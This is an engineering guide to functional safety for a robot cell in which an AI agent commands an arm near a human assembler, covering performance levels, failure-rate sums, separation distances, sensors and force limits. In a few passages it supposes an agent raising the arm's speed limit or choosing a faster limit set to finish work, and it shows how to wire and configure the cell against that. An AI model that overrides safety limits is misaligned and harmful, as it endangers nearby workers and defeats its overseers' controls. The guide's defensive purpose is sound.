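Nobody can list every instruction a person might give the robot, but the integrator can list the kinds that could cause trouble: those that leave the place or the object unclear, demand speed, or are not meant for the robot. For each kind, the integrator should check whether the worst resulting motion is still safe inside the envelope. Someone will eventually ask the arm to pass a hot coffee, and limits on speed and force are not enough to make that safe, because the coffee can scald a person however slowly the arm moves.

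### Estimating and reducing the risk

ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level (PL) for a hazard on whether the injury could be serious, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid the harm. A casting that hits the assembler's head at 2 metres per second could kill her, and she stands within reach all shift. The required level is therefore PL d if she could normally get out of the way, or PL e if she hardly could.

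An arm is harder to avoid when an agent controls it. People who work beside a programmed arm learn its cycle and keep their hands clear at the right moments, but they can't do this if the arm takes a new route each time. This worsens the avoidance rating, so the method points to PL e for the function that limits the speed, whereas the default in ISO 10218-2 is PL d. PL d is still defensible because ISO 10218 deals with one type of machine and therefore, as Hartmann and colleagues note, takes precedence over the general standards. But PL d leaves little margin, and the built-in safety functions of many arms reach no higher, so an integrator who wants more margin will usually do better to make the blow less severe, with a lighter arm or a padded gripper.

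ISO 13849-1 also allows the required performance level to be one grade lower where the hazardous event is unlikely. An integrator cannot use that allowance here, because it would rely on the agent rarely choosing a bad motion.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) ranks the ways to reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. In the example cell, inherently safe design means placing the bins low enough that the arm never has to rise to head height, and keeping the arm from turning towards the aisle with a steel mechanical stop, which neither an agent nor a software update can change.

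Safety functions belong with the guards and protective devices, and address the risks that good design does not remove. Training comes last, and it is less effective than usual in this cell because the trainer cannot tell the assembler where the arm will go.

### The list of safety functions

The integrator writes down each safety function precisely enough for someone else to build and test it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful model from a cell where a humanoid moves small cubes. In its specification, when something interrupts a light curtain or someone presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable standstill and not move again until a person acknowledges a manual reset. The robot must also stop if it loses its wireless connection.

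A list for the example cell could look like this:

| Safety function | Trigger | Reaction | Required PL | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Scanner detects someone in the outer zone | Arm slows to 250 mm/s; exceeding that speed triggers a stop | d | 150 ms |
| Protective stop | Scanner detects someone in the inner zone | Category 2 stop with monitored standstill | d | 150 ms |
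| Position limit | Arm or gripper reaches the edge of the permitted space | Category 1 stop | d | 100 ms |
| Contact force limit | Force on the arm exceeds the set value | Arm stops and releases the pressure | d | 50 ms |
| Gripper lock | Gripper leaves the space above the bins or tray | Gripper cannot open | d | 100 ms |
| Emergency stop | Someone presses the button | Category 1 stop | c | 100 ms |
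| Restart interlock | Any stop, or the return of power | No motion until a person presses reset | d | Active from the moment of the stop |

The levels for the protective stop, the reduced speed and the emergency stop are the defaults in ISO 10218-2, and the others are choices for this cell. A gripper locked shut cannot release a trapped finger, so the cell also needs a manual release.

Response time here runs from the trigger to the start of braking, and the arm needs further time to stop. The integrator adds up the slowest case at each stage. Ding and colleagues give up to 10 ms for their safety input module and up to 40 ms for one cycle of their safety controller. With a scanner that takes 80 ms to confirm a person, the total is 130 ms, which leaves 20 ms for the arm to begin braking. The example cell uses cables, but Ding and colleagues' humanoid also needs a wireless link, which normally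 takes 30 to 39 ms but may take up to 192 ms before a time-out stops the robot.

### Calculating the failure rate

To show that a function reaches its required level, the integrator divides the equipment into detection, evaluation and reaction and adds up their PFHD values, because a dangerous failure in any of them disables the function. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, cite the company's example of an emergency stop on ordinary machinery:

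| Part of the chain | Equipment | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button with two channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

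A total of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. This rate is slightly better than the range for PL e, which starts at 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the chain counts as PL e because there is no higher grade. About two thirds of the total comes from the safety controller and its modules.

A contactor is a heavy-duty switch, and one on its own could not achieve such a figure. The category describes how the circuit makes up for this. Categories B and 1 use a single channel, Category 2 adds regular tests, and Categories 3 and 4 normally use two channels. The two contactors form a Category 4 circuit. They are wired in series in the power supply, so either can cut the power. If one welds shut, the other still works, and the controller finds the fault before a second fault can combine with it.

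The circuit's own checks detect at least 99% of dangerous failures, a share called the diagnostic coverage. The input module compares the button's two channels, and the controller checks that both contactors have opened. Without those checks, one contactor could stay welded unnoticed for years, and if the other then welded too, the stop would no longer work.

Two channels also help little against a common-cause failure, where one event disables both, such as a power surge that welds both contactors. Under ISO 13849-1, the circuit needs at least 65 points, which are given for precautions such as separating the cables. For the IEC 62061 calculation, Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause, which they call conservative. This is probably the main reason the contactors come out five times worse in the right-hand column, though the chain still reaches SIL 3.

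These figures hold only for the components in the Siemens example, and each cell needs its own calculation. For the protective stop in the example cell, suppose the data sheets give 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the scanner and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the arm's built-in stop. With 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the evaluation, the total is 2.85 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within the range for PL d. If the two contactors replaced the built-in stop, the total would fall to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the range for PL e. The function would still be PL d if the scanner were only PL d, because a chain cannot have a higher level than its weakest part.

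### Why the agent gets no part in a safety function

The agent has no line in either of these sums. The argument for leaving it out runs as follows:

1. A safety function needs evidence that it reaches its required level, including a dangerous failure rate.
2. Nobody can establish a dangerous failure rate for the agent.
3. If one part of a chain has an unknown failure rate, so does the whole chain.
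4. A function that depends on the agent therefore cannot claim any performance level, so the agent gets no part in a safety function.
5. People near the arm need protection whatever the agent does, so the safety controller must be sufficient alone.

The argument for keeping the agent out of the safety functions depends mostly on the claim that nobody can establish the agent's failure rate. The ISO/IEC report supports this claim, saying that the performance of machine-learned functions is difficult to guarantee, that their behaviour is difficult to explain, and that a model will be wrong if its training data lacks important cases. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also moves away from what the developers tested. No practical amount of testing would be enough to establish the failure rate.

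Ordinary safety software, like the agent, has no measured failure rate. A programming error is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and disappears only when someone changes the design or the way of working. Standards address such errors by requiring developers to write a specification, review the code against it and test each requirement. The agent's behaviour comes mainly from data, and no specification covers what it should do with every image and sentence, so it has no accepted development process that could take the place of a failure rate.

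To check that the safety controller is enough on its own, the integrator can imagine replacing the agent with a program that always sends the worst command at the worst moment. If the assembler would still be safe, her safety doesn't depend on how often the agent fails. The controller can pass this check only for dangers it can limit. The check will also reveal dangers it can't limit, such as the knife and the coffee, which the integrator has to keep out of the arm's reach by other means.

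The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a comparable rule for autonomous mobile machinery. The control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor orders the machine's actions. The rule does not apply to an arm on a bench, but it is sensible to treat an agent's commands the same way as a remote supervisor's orders.

### The cost, and the case for using what the agent detects

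Separating the agent from the safety functions makes the cell slower. Suppose each casting needs two moves of 1.2 metres and four seconds for gripping and placing. At 1 metre per second, the arm would deliver about 560 castings an hour. At 250 mm per second, it would deliver about 265. The arm has to run at the slower speed whenever the assembler is at her usual place, even if the agent would never have moved it near her.

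Unnecessary stops also waste time, tempt people to defeat the scanner, and can wear out the equipment. ISO 13849-1 bases a contactor's failure rate partly on how often it switches. Suppose 10% of a type of contactor fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations. With ten stops a day on 250 working days a year, the average time to a dangerous failure is 5,200 years. With one stop a minute over eight-hour shifts, it is 108 years, and the contactor is due for replacement after about eleven years. An agent that constantly triggers stops can therefore wear out the contactors that help protect people from it. This is one reason to use a category 2 stop, which leaves the contactors closed, for the most frequent stop.

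The agent's cameras could prevent some of these stops. A floor scanner detects legs at ankle height, but it cannot tell a person from a parts trolley, and it misses a hand that reaches across the bench. A camera with a good neural network might distinguish the person from the trolley and also detect the hand.

One way to use that information is to let the agent make the robot more cautious but never less. The agent may slow or stop the robot when it detects a hand, but the safety controller's limits stay the same. Ding and colleagues treat a laser-based obstacle stop on their humanoid this way. They run it as an extra and leave it out of the safety argument because they have not established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence. The arrangement is sound as long as nobody depends on the extra. If the integrator shrinks the scanner's zones because the agent "always slows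 down anyway", the agent has become part of the safety function.

Other engineers want to give AI a formal safety role. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check, and run the system on two small processors in parallel. They present their prototype as a step towards Category 3 and PL d, but acknowledge that AI perception is probabilistic while the standards require deterministic behaviour. Duplicate processors protect against a broken chip, but if both run the same network, an unfamiliar jacket may cause both to make the same mistake at once. Spare hardware does not prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

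In the EU, this route may also mean an assessment by a notified body. Guidance is being developed. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A companion document with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

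For the example cell, a formal safety role for AI hardly seems worth the trouble, because the arm is safe when it stops and ordinary equipment can stop it. The case for one is stronger where no conventional sensor can detect the danger, or where stopping is dangerous.

### Keeping the agent away from the limits

None of these measures will protect people if the agent can raise the robot's speed limit from 250 mm per second to 2,500, which it might do to finish a batch by noon.

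The simplest protection is to give the agent no route to the safety controller. Its computer connects to the interface that accepts target positions for the arm, while the scanner, the emergency stop and the safety controller have their own wiring. If safety messages must share a network with other traffic, a protocol such as PROFIsafe numbers each message, sets a time limit and adds a checksum, so a lost or corrupted message leads to a stop. ISO 10218:2025 requires countermeasures against corruption, delay and masking, in which an ordinary message is mistaken for a safety message. These measures mainly protect against faults. Protecting against software that deliberately composes a message with a correct number and checksum requires authentication or a separate cable.

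The 2025 edition requires measures against unauthorised changes to the settings. The checksum is a short code calculated from all the settings, so changing any of them, such as the speed limit, changes the code. It does not prevent changes, and anyone with the right password can produce a new valid code. The integrator should therefore keep a record of the approved code outside the controller, such as on a signed sheet, and compare it with the controller's current code after every service visit or agent update.

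AI can also affect the safety functions in two indirect ways that are easy to miss. First, many safety controllers can switch between sets of limits, such as a fast set for an empty cell and a slow set for an occupied one. The signal that selects the set must come from the scanner, because an agent that can choose the fast set can bypass the slow limits without editing them. Second, an engineer may use an AI coding assistant to help configure the safety controller. The ISO/IEC report treats using AI to design safety functions as separate from putting AI inside them. If an assistant helps with the configuration, a person has to check the resulting limits before locking them.

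After a stop, only a person may allow the arm to move again. The safety controller in PLCnext's manual page *Details of the application example* blocks motion after it starts up and again after someone releases the emergency stop. Each block lasts until someone presses the reset button.

In that example, the button is connected to an ordinary input rather than a safety input, and operators in Ding and colleagues' cell acknowledge the reset through an operator interface. Both designs need care once an agent is on the network, because software may be able to imitate a press or a click. In the example cell, the reset is a physical button wired directly to a safety input, placed out of the arm's reach where the person pressing it can see the whole bench. Pressing it only permits a start, and the assembler then gives a separate start command. Some collaborative cells resume automatically once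 the scanner shows an empty zone, but this one does not, because a scanner that monitors the floor cannot detect a technician kneeling on the bench.

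## Setting the distance at which the robot must slow or stop

If the scanner's inner zone in the example cell is too small, someone can reach the arm while it is still moving, and if it is too large, the arm stops for people who were never in danger. In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the integrator calculates the size of the zones from the speeds and delays involved.

The SSM formulas in Annex L of ISO 10218-2 originated in ISO/TS 15066, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes each term of that earlier version.

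### The terms of the formula

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance between person and robot at which the robot can still stop in time. The calculation assumes that the person and the arm are heading straight for each other, and adds up six distances:

- The person's travel while the system reacts and the arm brakes.
- The arm's travel during the reaction time. Braking has not begun yet, so the arm is still at full speed.
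- The arm's travel while braking. If it slows evenly, its average speed is half its starting speed.
- The intrusion allowance, which is how far a hand or foot can get past the edge of the sensor's zone before the sensor detects it.
- The uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- The uncertainty in the arm's measured position.

Let K be the person's speed, v the arm's speed, t the reaction time and a the rate at which the arm brakes. C is the intrusion allowance, and Zd and Zr are the uncertainties for the person and the robot. The arm needs v/a seconds to brake, so the distance is:

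S = K(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + C + Zd + Zr

For the example cell, t is 0.15 s, which matches the response time in the list of safety functions. The arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the allowance is 0.25 m and the uncertainties are set to zero for now. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used the same four values for a standard SSM controller on a real arm.

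At 1.0 m/s, the arm takes 0.4 s to brake, and the person walks 0.88 m in the 0.55 s before it stops. The arm moves 0.15 m before braking and 0.20 m while braking. With the allowance, the total is 1.48 m.

| Arm speed | Person's travel | Arm's travel, reacting | Arm's travel, braking | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
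| 1.0 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of every total. An integrator who wants a smaller zone should therefore look first for avoidable delays, such as those from a slow sensor or network. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 16 cm, not counting the arm's own movement.

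### From distance to permitted speed

The same formula also works backwards. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves it for the fastest speed at which the arm may approach a person at distance S:

v = √(K² + (at)² − 2a(C − S)) − at − K

When a person is 1.0 m away, the arm in the example cell may move at up to about 0.56 m/s. It must be stationary by the time the person is 0.49 m away, because the person could cover 0.24 m during the reaction time and the allowance takes up the other 0.25 m.

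A controller that receives the person's position can apply this formula continuously and slow the arm gradually as they approach. A scanner with fixed zones detects only that someone has crossed a line. It doesn't track the arm either, so the integrator measures each zone from the nearest point the arm can reach, which for the assembler is the edge of the tray.

The inner boundary should be 0.70 m from that point, since the arm has already slowed to 250 mm per second when someone reaches this boundary. An arm moving at 2.0 m/s takes 0.85 s to react and slow to that speed. In that time the person and the arm could move 2.45 m closer together, and they must still be 0.70 m apart afterward, so the outer boundary has to be at 3.15 m. This is 28 cm more than the 2.87 m in the table, because an arm that slows first and stops later has to react twice.

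The arm's speed, v, is less certain when an agent controls the arm than when a fixed program does. The formula assumes that this speed stays constant until braking starts, but the agent may have just commanded an acceleration. Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s when the person crosses the line, and it accelerates at 2.5 m/s² throughout the reaction time. It then starts braking from nearly 1.4 m/s, and the distance it needs is 1.93 m instead of 1.48 m. The safest value for v is therefore the highest speed that the safety controller permits, whatever the arm's current speed.

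Some research systems let people get much closer. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes controllers that calculate every position the arm and the person could reach in the next few moments. They can keep the arm moving with someone about 0.2 m away, but only if a sensor continuously measures the person's pose. In a factory, that sensor would be part of the safety function and would need a performance level.

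### ISO 13855 and its 2024 edition

ISO 13855 covers where to place safeguards on all kinds of machinery. Its 2010 edition used the formula S = KT + C, where T is the total time until the machine has stopped. The SSM formula uses the same KT for the person's travel. The older formula has no terms for the machine's travel because S is measured from the edge of a fixed danger zone.

The approach speed, K, is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, if the distance calculated at 2.0 m/s exceeds 0.50 m, the designer may recalculate it at 1.6 m/s but must keep at least 0.50 m. In the example cell, the standstill distance is 0.55 m at 2.0 m/s and 0.49 m at 1.6 m/s, so under this rule it would be 0.50 m.

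In SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), Chris Soranno, who manages safety standards at a sensor maker, says the third edition came out on 21 November 2024. Its formula is S = KT + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C as the distance a body part can reach past the device. Z is an additional distance for application-specific factors such as measurement errors, reflections and brakes that lose torque. Pilz adds that S may never be less than 100 mm, and that a designer who measures T must use the highest of ten results. If the designer used the average, the distance would be too short for roughly half of the stops.

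The new edition also covers moving dangers. For these, Pilz gives an extra term, SM, for the machine's travel towards the person, including a component for acceleration during the reaction time. For the example arm at a steady 1.0 m/s, SM is 0.35 m, the sum of the 0.15 m and 0.20 m in the table. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the preview of the standard, calls this a dynamic separation distance and describes it as meant for mobile applications.

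Ding and colleagues faced the same problem when they placed a light curtain beside their humanoid, which can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. They restricted the robot's waypoints and commanded speed, and used the longest stopping time they had measured to calculate the distance. They describe this distance as a worst-case bound and do not claim that it is certified, partly because a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and gait.

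ISO 10218-2 takes precedence for the example cell, but ISO 13855 is still useful for its assumptions, which are easy to overlook. It covers people aged 14 and over, and it leaves out running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.65 m while the example arm stops from 1.0 m/s, nearly twice the 0.88 m the calculation allows. If the cell is next to a door that people hurry through at the end of a shift, the integrator should assume a higher approach speed in the calculation or put up a barrier.

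### What realistic values do to the cell

The uncertainties are never zero, and reaction times tend to increase once the parts are connected. Suppose the scanner's position error is 10 cm, the arm's is 2 cm, and the reaction time is 0.30 s.

| | First calculation | Realistic values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 0.25 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.10 m |
| Distance at 1.0 m/s | 1.48 m | 1.99 m |
| Permitted speed with a person at 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
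| Standstill distance | 0.49 m | 0.85 m |

An assembler who works 0.9 m from the tray was outside the inner zone in the first calculation, but she is inside it with the realistic values, so the arm stops for as long as she stands there.

The intrusion allowance of 0.25 m is an even bigger problem. It comes from an experiment in which cameras tracked the person's body, and Parma and colleagues used it to allow for errors in predicting human movement. The floor scanner detects only the assembler's legs, and her hands can be far ahead of them. For a horizontal zone, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set the allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the scanning plane, with a minimum of 850 mm. At a height of 200 mm, that is 1.12 m. Even with the original reaction time and no uncertainties, the inner zone would have to extend 1.57 m from the tray, and she could not reach the castings without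 stopping the arm.

The distance alone therefore cannot protect her hands while she works at the tray. Protecting them takes either a sensor that detects hands or a limit on the force of contact. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, combined slowing with distance and a limit on contact force. Their robot ran fast while the person was far away and slowed, as the person approached, to a speed at which a collision would stay within the limits for the body part. In the example cell, the scanner would likewise make sure that the arm has slowed before the assembler can touch it, and the force limit would protect her from then on. The inner zone's stop would still be useful for other people who walk up to the bench.

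### Sensors that can detect a person

*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) points out that speed and separation monitoring (SSM) relies on observer systems outside the robot. The choice of sensor affects the reaction time, the allowance and the uncertainty. The figures below are typical, and the data sheet for the particular sensor model takes priority over them.

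| Sensor | Usual rating | Typical response time | Where it can miss a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | PL e for the best type | 10 to 30 ms | Anywhere beyond the curtain |
| Laser scanner | PL d | 60 to 120 ms | Above or below its plane, and behind objects |
| Safety radar | Up to PL d | About 100 ms | Behind metal, or when the person keeps very still |
| Safety-rated 3D camera | PL c or PL d | 100 to 300 ms | Behind objects, and in glare, dust or steam |
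| Ultrasonic sensor | PL d for a few models, none for most | Tens to hundreds of ms | Behind objects, or when soft clothing absorbs the sound |

A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams between two posts that stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. Ding and colleagues give its intrusion allowance as 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 30 mm object, roughly a hand, needs an allowance of only 128 mm. But a curtain across the open front of the example bench would stop the arm each time the assembler reached for a casting, and it could not detect her once she had stepped right through.

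A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Radar works better in dust and poor light but locates people less precisely, so the formula must include a larger uncertainty. Ultrasonic sensors time an echo, which takes about 12 ms to return from an object 2 m away. ISO lists light curtains, laser scanners and two kinds of safety camera among the devices that ISO 13855 covers. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits radar and ultrasonic sensors, so an integrator who uses either will have to justify more of the calculation independently.

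For the example cell, the obvious alternative to the scanner is a safety-rated 3D camera above the bench, which could detect a hand before it reaches the tray. If the camera takes 0.2 s to respond and the scanner 0.08 s, the extra delay adds 22 cm to the required distance at an arm speed of 250 mm per second. The camera would probably still allow a shorter distance overall, because it wouldn't need the 1.12 m allowance for an undetected reach.

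Sensors mounted on the arm itself can shorten the delay. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for such an arm, before adding the sensor's uncertainty and the intrusion allowance. It assumes a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms, a stopping distance of 50 mm and a maximum speed of 5 m/s. These values cannot all belong to the same stop if the arm brakes evenly. Stopping from 5 m/s in 100 ms would take 250 mm, and an arm that stops in 100 ms over 50 mm must have started at about 1 m/s. The short separation distance is realistic if another safety function keeps the arm slow enough to stop within 50 mm.

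### Neural networks that recognise people

None of the sensors in the table needs to recognise people. A safety-rated camera, for example, can measure depth by comparing two images and react to any large enough object in the wrong place. ISO defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece, such as a cylinder of a given diameter, which an assessor can check in a laboratory. A neural network can recognise people and distinguish a hand from a head, but no test piece represents every person it will have to recognise.

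Bricher and Müller tested four networks with a depth camera beside a robot that tightened screws on an engine block, and compared them with an ordinary safety laser scanner.

| Detection method | Longest delay | Person's travel in that time | Allowance for depth error | Average robot cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the whole body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the whole body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
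| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | not reported | not reported | not reported | 27.0 s |

The most precise network was also the slowest, so the extra distance a person could walk before it responded offset much of its gain in accuracy. All four networks still gave shorter cycle times than the scanner, by up to about 15%. The ranking is a rough guide at best, because the comparison involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, and newer graphics cards would run the networks faster. More seriously for safety, the system failed to detect a body at all in certain poses. Bricher and Müller describe the work as a feasibility study and state that it is not a certified safety system.

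It is hard to turn such misses into a PFHD. For example, a network that processes ten images a second and overlooks a visible person in one image out of a thousand would miss someone who is constantly present 36 times an hour. A single miss is harmless if the next image corrects it. If only four misses in a row were dangerous, and each miss were independent of the last, a dangerous sequence would occur about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is in the range for PL e.

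But the misses are correlated. A technician in a reflective coat who crouches behind a bin looks almost the same in the fourth image as in the first, so the network will probably overlook them in all four. The rate of dangerous misses therefore depends on how often people do this, which varies between factories. These misses are systematic failures, like programming errors, so a manufacturer can't measure their rate on a test bench as it can measure how fast a relay contact wears out.

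Measuring the rate of dangerous misses directly would take a single cell about 342 years. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million hours, the limit for PL d, someone would have to observe about three million hours without one. A thousand cells could collect those hours in about four months, but they would need a second, better detector to identify people the first one missed. The result would hold only for that version of the network and for factories like those where the data was collected.

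Recorded examples of dangerous moments are also rare. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) compares nine collections of human–robot recordings, including its own, and finds only three with both intended contact and accidental collisions. Its collection contains 4,431 labelled laser scans of staged scenes, in which an actor behaved as if the robot had hit them by accident. The scans are useful for developing a detector but far too few to establish a failure rate.

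ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, does not solve this. It sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods suited to the technology, and no known methods are enough for the third. A network that recognises people would belong in the second class at best. The unfinished TS 22440 series is meant to build on the report with requirements, guidance and examples.

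### Which part a safety rating covers

Makers of sensors and robots increasingly advertise safety ratings for products that contain AI, but a rating can be correct without covering the AI itself. In Bricher and Müller's set-up, a network located the person and ordinary software calculated the distance. A safety controller then received the permitted speed over a standard network connection and passed it to the robot through safety-rated outputs. A certificate for the controller would show only that it reliably passes on whatever speed it receives. If the network overlooked the person, the controller would still send the robot a high speed through its safety-rated outputs.

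The same question applies to Nvidia's safety system for humanoids. A rating for its processor or operating system would cover faults in the chip and errors in the basic software, but not how often the system misses a person. Before using such a product in a safety function, an integrator should ask for the assessor's certificate and check which function it covers, the performance level, the conditions under which it holds and the software version. If the certificate covers only a computing platform, the customer has to supply evidence of how reliably the system detects people.

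Parma and colleagues write that sensor makers have begun to offer certified real-time tracking of people, following a 2022 specification for safety cameras, IEC TS 61496-4-3. Because the specification covers stereo vision, which measures depth from two images, certified tracking is the most promising route for a cell that needs continuous distances. In their own experiments, Parma and colleagues used an ordinary stereo camera to find the person's joints and a radar-camera sensor to check the position. Ding and colleagues claim that established methods can evaluate the sensors and safety controller in their humanoid cell, but they do not claim this for the robot's own reaction to a stop signal.

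These limits may change. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a device's operating principle often prevents it from being used as a safety component, but that technical progress can overcome this within a few years. Laser scanners and cameras both became safety devices this way. But their makers had a defined object to detect and a test for detecting it, and nobody yet has an equivalent definition and test for detecting any person in any pose.

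### How a correct calculation can fail

A separation distance that was correct becomes too short if the robot brakes less strongly, as it can with a heavier load. Suppose the integrator used stopping data for an empty gripper, and a 5 kg casting reduces the deceleration from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s². At a robot speed of 1.0 m/s, the required distance would grow from 1.48 m to 1.69 m. Only 5 cm of the increase comes from the arm's longer braking path. The other 16 cm is how far the person walks in the extra 0.1 s the arm takes to stop.

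An agent might also pick up something heavier, such as two castings stuck together or a toolbox left in a bin. The calculation should therefore use stopping data for the arm's full 10 kg capacity, even though the heaviest casting and the gripper weigh only 7 kg combined. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the contents list of ISO 10218-2, lists a separate section on payload settings. Many arms use the payload setting to plan their braking, so the agent should not be able to change it.

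Fixtures can hide people from a sensor. A trolley 0.6 m wide and 1 m from the scanner hides a strip that is 1.8 m wide at a distance of 3 m. Someone walking along the strip is first detected at its edge, perhaps 0.9 m from an arm moving at full speed. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes extending a tracking system with several laser scanners so that it also monitors which areas are hidden. The system can then treat a hidden area as if someone were in it. Doing this everywhere makes the arm slow most of the time, so it is usually better to add a second scanner on the other side, or to give the trolley a parking place fixed to the floor and fence off the gap behind it.

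Standard SSM can cause many unnecessary stops, which tempt people to bypass the scanner. Parma and colleagues simulated a standard SSM controller for 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements. The arm ran at 15% of its programmed speed on average and completed 41 laps. A predictive controller that could steer around the person completed 994, although it strayed far from the planned path. The person in the recordings was probably near the arm more than in most jobs, but a supervisor who expected several hundred laps and got 41 would be tempted to switch the scanner off.

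People who bypass a protective device usually do something simple, such as turning the scanner a few degrees, loading a smaller zone or leaving the cell in maintenance mode. ISO 10218-2 allows certain interruptions and has separate sections on muting, which is the automatic and temporary suspension of a protective device, and on overriding the device by hand. Muting might let a trolley of castings through a light curtain, as long as it cannot let a person through unnoticed. When staff invent a permanent workaround, nothing ensures that it meets this condition.

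Removing the causes of the stops is safer than shrinking the zones. The integrator can log when each stop happened and which part of the zone triggered it. If most stops come from people using the aisle, moving the aisle by half a metre may be enough. If they come from the assembler leaning forward, the tray is in the wrong place. The agent can also help by choosing routes that keep the arm further from her and by picking from the far bins while she is at the tray.

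## Setting limits on force and pressure for contact

A separation distance cannot protect the assembler's hands while she works at the tray, so the example cell needs power and force limiting (PFL) there to keep any contact harmless.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, still advises keeping contact to a minimum. The layout should rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and nothing may touch the eyes or larynx. Clamping is tolerable only for the arms and hands. The guide also warns that large, heavy, angular workpieces do not suit PFL. The example cell's 5 kg metal casting comes close to that description, so the cell is a hard case for PFL.

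### Clamping and free impact

The standard classes contact as quasi-static if the gripper pins the assembler's hand to the tray, and as transient if the arm knocks her forearm in passing and the forearm recoils. The limits for transient contact are higher because the body tolerates more force for a short time.

Clamping also begins with an impact, because the robot arm hits the hand before pressing on it. Clamping therefore requires two checks, one of the initial peak force and one of the force that remains while the hand is trapped.

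### Where the limits come from

Annex M of ISO 10218-2 divides the body into 12 regions with 29 measuring points. Each region has a force limit and each point has a pressure limit. The values come unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. DGUV reproduces them:

| Region | Force, clamped | Force, free impact | Pressure, clamped | Stiffness |
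|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |

The pressure limits come from a study of 100 volunteers at the University of Mainz. A device slowly pressed a metal plunger, 14 mm square with rounded edges, against each test point on the body until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure.

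The force limits come instead from 180 publications on injuries, from which DGUV's research institute took them. They mark the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the usual medical scale. The doubling for free impact comes from two older publications. DGUV considers this factor cautious, because the literature gives factors of at least two and usually more.

### From a force limit to a speed

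An integrator cannot directly set the force of a collision to a value such as 280 N, but can limit the arm's speed. To derive the permitted speed, Zanella and colleagues model the robot as a mass M moving at speed v, the body part as a mass B at rest, and the soft tissue as a spring of stiffness k between them.

1. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which is Mv/(M + B) because momentum is conserved.
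2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½mv², where m = MB/(M + B). This m is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses.
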